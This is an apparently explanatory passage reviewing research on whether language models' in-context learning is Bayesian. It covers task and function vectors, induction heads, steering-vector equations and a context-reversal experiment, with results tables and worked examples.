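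The claim that a model's updating is Bayesian becomes testable once the hypotheses are specified. If they are possible biases of a single coin, the flips are exchangeable under any prior, so their order shouldn't affect the forecast. No prior is consistent with a model that forecasts 0.44 after one order and 0.81 after another. In the experiment with normal numbers, uncertainty about the mean can only increase the variance of a Bayesian's generated numbers, so no prior over the mean gives a variance below the stated 1. GPT-3.5's variance of 0.71 is hard to explain even as uncertainty about the stated variance, because the prompt contained 100 numbers against which to check it.

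One prior also has to fit all the results for the same model. After a few tosses, GPT-3.5 was more certain about the coin than the Bayesian predictor. A prior concentrated near the coin's true bias could explain this, but a predictor with that prior would also be unusually certain after many tosses, when GPT-3.5 was unusually uncertain. Falck and colleagues use this to argue against the suggestion that the model is Bayesian with a strange prior.

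Researchers can also set the prior by choosing the training data. Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers on regression problems with descriptions that were right 90% of the time. Without demonstrations, an ideal predictor trained on this data should give a description a weight of 0.90. The networks gave it about 0.88, even in a test where every description was right. The Bayesian account predicts this mistake from the training data. Raventós and colleagues had earlier used the same approach with lists of regression tasks. Researchers can't set a large language model's prior this way, but they can fit it on some prompts and test it on others.

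The short memory for coin flips could be tested in a similar way. Suppose a model gives old flips little weight because its prior is that coins change about every eight flips. After several hundred flips of a coin that never changes, a Bayesian with that prior would conclude that changes are rare and start to give old flips more weight. If the model still relied on the last eight, its short memory would need a different explanation, perhaps that it counts poorly over long prompts. *BayesBench* (2026) uses a format that could check this, in which the user reports one flip per message and the last message also includes the total numbers of heads and tails. If the totals made the forecasts much better, the problem would be the counting rather than the prior.

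## Tasks as vectors inside the model

Almost all the evidence so far comes from models' outputs. If a model infers the task from the demonstrations, its activations should also contain a representation of the task, much as Karvonen's chess networks contained an estimate of the players' skill. Researchers have looked for this representation by copying activations from one prompt into another.

### Moving a task between prompts

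A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA-7B), and each layer in turn adds something to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head adds a weighted mixture of information about the earlier tokens to the current token's vector. After the last layer, the final token's vector determines the probabilities for the next token.

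Suppose the task is to give the opposite of a word:

```
hot → cold
tall → short
early → late
empty →
```

The researchers run the model on this prompt and record the vector at the last arrow after one of the middle layers. They then run the model on a prompt with no demonstrations, just "big →", and replace the vector at the arrow with the recorded one at the same layer. If the model continues with "small", the information that the task is antonyms must have come from the recorded vector. The first prompt ends with a different word, so the vector can't simply contain the answer "small".

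Hendel, Geva and Globerson did this in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), using seven open base models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters and 18 tasks with one-token answers. With the inserted vector, the models kept about 80% to 90% of their few-shot accuracy, compared with 10% to 20% without it. The table shows some of the results for LLaMA-13B.

| Task | No demonstrations | Inserted vector | Few-shot prompt |
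|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |

The method sometimes worked much less well. Pythia-2.8B translated 76% of English words into Spanish with demonstrations, but only 26% with the inserted vector.

Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt with demonstrations of another. When the demonstrations put verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a prompt that turned "go" into "going", the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The later layers evidently relied mostly on the vector, even though the demonstrations were still available to them.

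The researchers also converted some of LLaMA-13B's vectors directly into words. The French-to-English vector produced a list that included "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. But most of the other words were unrelated, and the same procedure on Pythia-12B gave words like "in", "and" and "the", so we usually can't identify the task this way.

### The heads that carry the task

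Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect independently and traced it to particular attention heads. They first averaged each head's output over many proper prompts for a task. Then they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which pair "hot" with "late", for example, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. The effect of a head is

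P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt).

In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they selected the ten with the largest average effect across tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs on a task is its function vector. They tested this vector by adding it to the model's activations about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French. It counts only the questions that the model got right with ten proper demonstrations, but dropping this restriction made little difference for GPT-J.

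| Model | No demonstrations | With vector | Shuffled answers | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Demonstrations with shuffled answers worked much better than no demonstrations, which agrees with Min and colleagues' finding that demonstrations also show the layout and the possible answers. The vector worked best when the prompt also supplied this information, so it probably doesn't contain everything the model takes from demonstrations.

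The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a sentence about looking up "credible" in a dictionary, it normally wrote that the word means "believable", but with the antonym vector it wrote "unbelievable".

The later layers must do something with the vector that depends on the word, because adding a fixed amount v to every word's meaning could not produce antonyms. If adding v to "big" gives "small", adding v to "small" must give "big". Adding v twice would then change nothing, so v would have to be zero. Adding the vector near the end of the network also had almost no effect, which suggests that it triggers an operation in the layers that follow. This looks like task recognition, since the operation is already in the weights.

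On some tasks, including synonyms and sentiment, the vector had little effect in GPT-J. The failure on sentiment is unfortunate because many of the experiments with wrong labels used that task. Combining vectors also gave mixed results. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "copy the last item in a list", added the one for "give the capital of the first country" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% with ten demonstrations. When they used the same method for the antonym of the last word, GPT-J was right 7% of the time, against 25% with demonstrations.

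### A summary is not yet a posterior

These experiments show that a model can compress demonstrations into a summary, and that this summary causes it to perform the task. The summary resembles the counts of heads and tails in the coin game, but a model that ran gradient descent on the demonstrations would also produce a summary, namely its fitted coefficients.

The experiments don't show that the vector represents a probability for each possible task. Both groups measured accuracy, which depends only on the model's top answer. Todd and colleagues also averaged over many prompts, which removes any difference in confidence between prompts.

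An ambiguous prompt would be a better test. The demonstrations "sheep → sheep" and "deer → deer" fit both forming plurals and copying the word, so an ideal predictor that then saw "cat →" would divide its probability between "cats" and "cat". If the vector represents a posterior, inserting it should produce the same division, and adding "dog → dogs" to the original prompt should shift the division sharply towards "cats". Even these results would not show how the model computed the probabilities.

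*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) says that how these vectors form is poorly understood, and conjectures that each is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. Bayesian updating adds the log-likelihoods of independent examples, but plain averaging also uses a sum, so the conjecture wouldn't settle whether the computation is Bayesian.

### The case for copying

Pattern copying needs no summary of the task, and researchers understand its mechanism much better. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Zelda Marsh" and later "Zelda", an induction head raises the probability that "Marsh" comes next.

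This takes two heads in different layers. The first marks each token with information about the token before it, so "Marsh" is marked as coming after "Zelda". When "Zelda" appears again, the second head, called the induction head, gives a high weight to tokens with that mark and copies them into the prediction. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence that was not in the training data.

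Olsson and colleagues propose that heads in large models also do a looser version of this, matching similar text as well as identical text, and that this accounts for most in-context learning. In a prompt of film reviews, such a head could give a high weight to the label of a similar earlier review and copy it. It would follow flipped labels and learn "foo" and "bar" without representing a task or a writer. This kind of copying would also explain why the model repeated the mistake in the demonstrations about a chef, and why a simple program that copies the most common label from similar examples did so well in Mishra and colleagues' experiment.

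The evidence comes from 34 transformers examined during training. In each model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same period. Design changes that shifted when the heads could form also shifted when the improvement occurred. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues call the evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models.

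*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds newer support, reporting that disabling all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion weights did far worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

The account explains antonyms and translations less well, because the right answer appears nowhere in the prompt. If the prompt gives "hot → cold" and "tall → short" and then asks for the opposite of "big", an attention head that matches "big" to "tall" and copies the word after "tall" would produce "short" instead of "small".

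### Which heads matter

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They identified induction heads by how strongly each head attends to the correct token in a repeated random sequence, and function-vector heads by Todd and colleagues' measure. The top 2% of heads on each measure were mostly different, with no overlap in seven models. But function-vector heads typically scored higher on the induction measure than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads scored similarly high on the function-vector measure.

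Because of this correlation, disabling induction heads can also disable heads that carry the task, so Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered it considerably.

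The conflict with Olsson and colleagues arises largely because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. That improvement includes any benefit from context, such as knowing a character's name. On this measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million weights, though the difference shrank as models grew.

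The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads for their behaviour on random sequences. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Still, the result is strong evidence that literal copying isn't the main mechanism of few-shot prompting in these models.

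Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the copying done by induction heads helps function-vector heads develop. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and none changed in the opposite direction. Their study didn't test the idea by blocking induction heads during training.

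### Demonstrations and added vectors in one equation

If a vector can replace demonstrations, the two should combine predictably. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* treats both as ways to change a model's belief, with demonstrations providing evidence and an added vector changing the prior.

The main experiments gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 demonstrations in which the Assistant answered "yes" or "no" to questions about itself as a certain persona would, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The researchers also made a vector for each persona in the way Karvonen made his skill vector, by contrasting the persona's answers with the opposite ones. They added this vector with different multipliers, including negative ones. The equation is

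log odds of the persona's answer = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α),

where N is the number of demonstrations and m is the multiplier. The constant b represents the prior log odds, and a, γ and α are also fitted to the model's behaviour.

Suppose b is −6, a is 2, γ is 2 and α is 0.5. Without the vector, the persona's answer reaches a probability of 50% after nine demonstrations, because 2 × √9 = 6 brings the log odds to zero. With m = 1, this takes four demonstrations, and with m = −1 it takes 16.

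The researchers fitted the constants on some multipliers and predicted the model's answers on others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas. The equation also predicted how many demonstrations the model would need to reach 50%, with a correlation of 0.97. A 70-billion-weight Llama model adopted the personas after only a few demonstrations, and the equation fitted its answers equally well.

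The additive effect is a prediction that could have failed. But an ordinary statistical classifier also adds up its inputs to get log odds, so the equation would fit a system that has no beliefs. The exponent also departs from ideal updating. If the demonstrations are independent and equally informative, each adds the same amount of evidence, so α should be zero. In the equation, later demonstrations count for less.

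It also describes averages over many prompts, and it fails for large multipliers, which push the answers towards 50% regardless of the demonstrations. All the demonstrations matched the persona, so the experiment didn't test conflicting evidence. Six matching answers and two opposite ones should have a weaker effect than eight matching ones, and a Bayesian account ought to predict how much weaker.

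### Inferring a context that changes

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used a task in which the latent variable changes partway through the prompt. A participant sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", and chooses left or right. A correct choice earns $25 or $5 and a wrong one earns nothing. Later, the correct choice for every word reverses without warning.

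A participant who has memorised each word separately will get every word wrong once after the switch. One who infers that the hidden context has changed can reverse the choices for the other three words after a single error. Language models received the history of earlier trials as text. In the sessions that Zeng and Wang classified as showing inference, accuracy on the trial after the first error was over 90% for people and about 80% for models.

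These two figures are less informative than they look, because Zeng and Wang classified the sessions by accuracy on that same trial. The share of sessions that showed inference is more informative, and it was significantly lower for models than for people. Among open models, it rose with model size.

In the open models, the researchers then examined the activations just before each choice. In sessions with inference, the activations differed between the two contexts in a more consistent way across words, choices and rewards. A classifier trained to identify the context under some conditions therefore worked better under others than it did in sessions without inference. This pattern was clearest in the middle and higher layers. When the researchers trained models to have it in the higher layers, sessions with inference became 2.7 times as common. This suggests the pattern helps produce the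 behaviour, although the training may have changed other things too.

The task can't show whether the models represent degrees of belief, because its rewards are reliable. A single $0 after a run of correct choices proves that the context has changed, so a simple two-way switch would work as well as a posterior. Unreliable rewards would make it possible to distinguish a switch from a posterior. If 20% of outcomes were wrong and the context changed on 5% of trials, a Bayesian who had been sure of the context would put the probability of a change at 17% after one unexpected $0, and at 51% after a second $0 for another choice based on the old context. Activations that moved part of the way towards the other context after the first $0, and further after the second, would be much better evidence that a model represents a probability.
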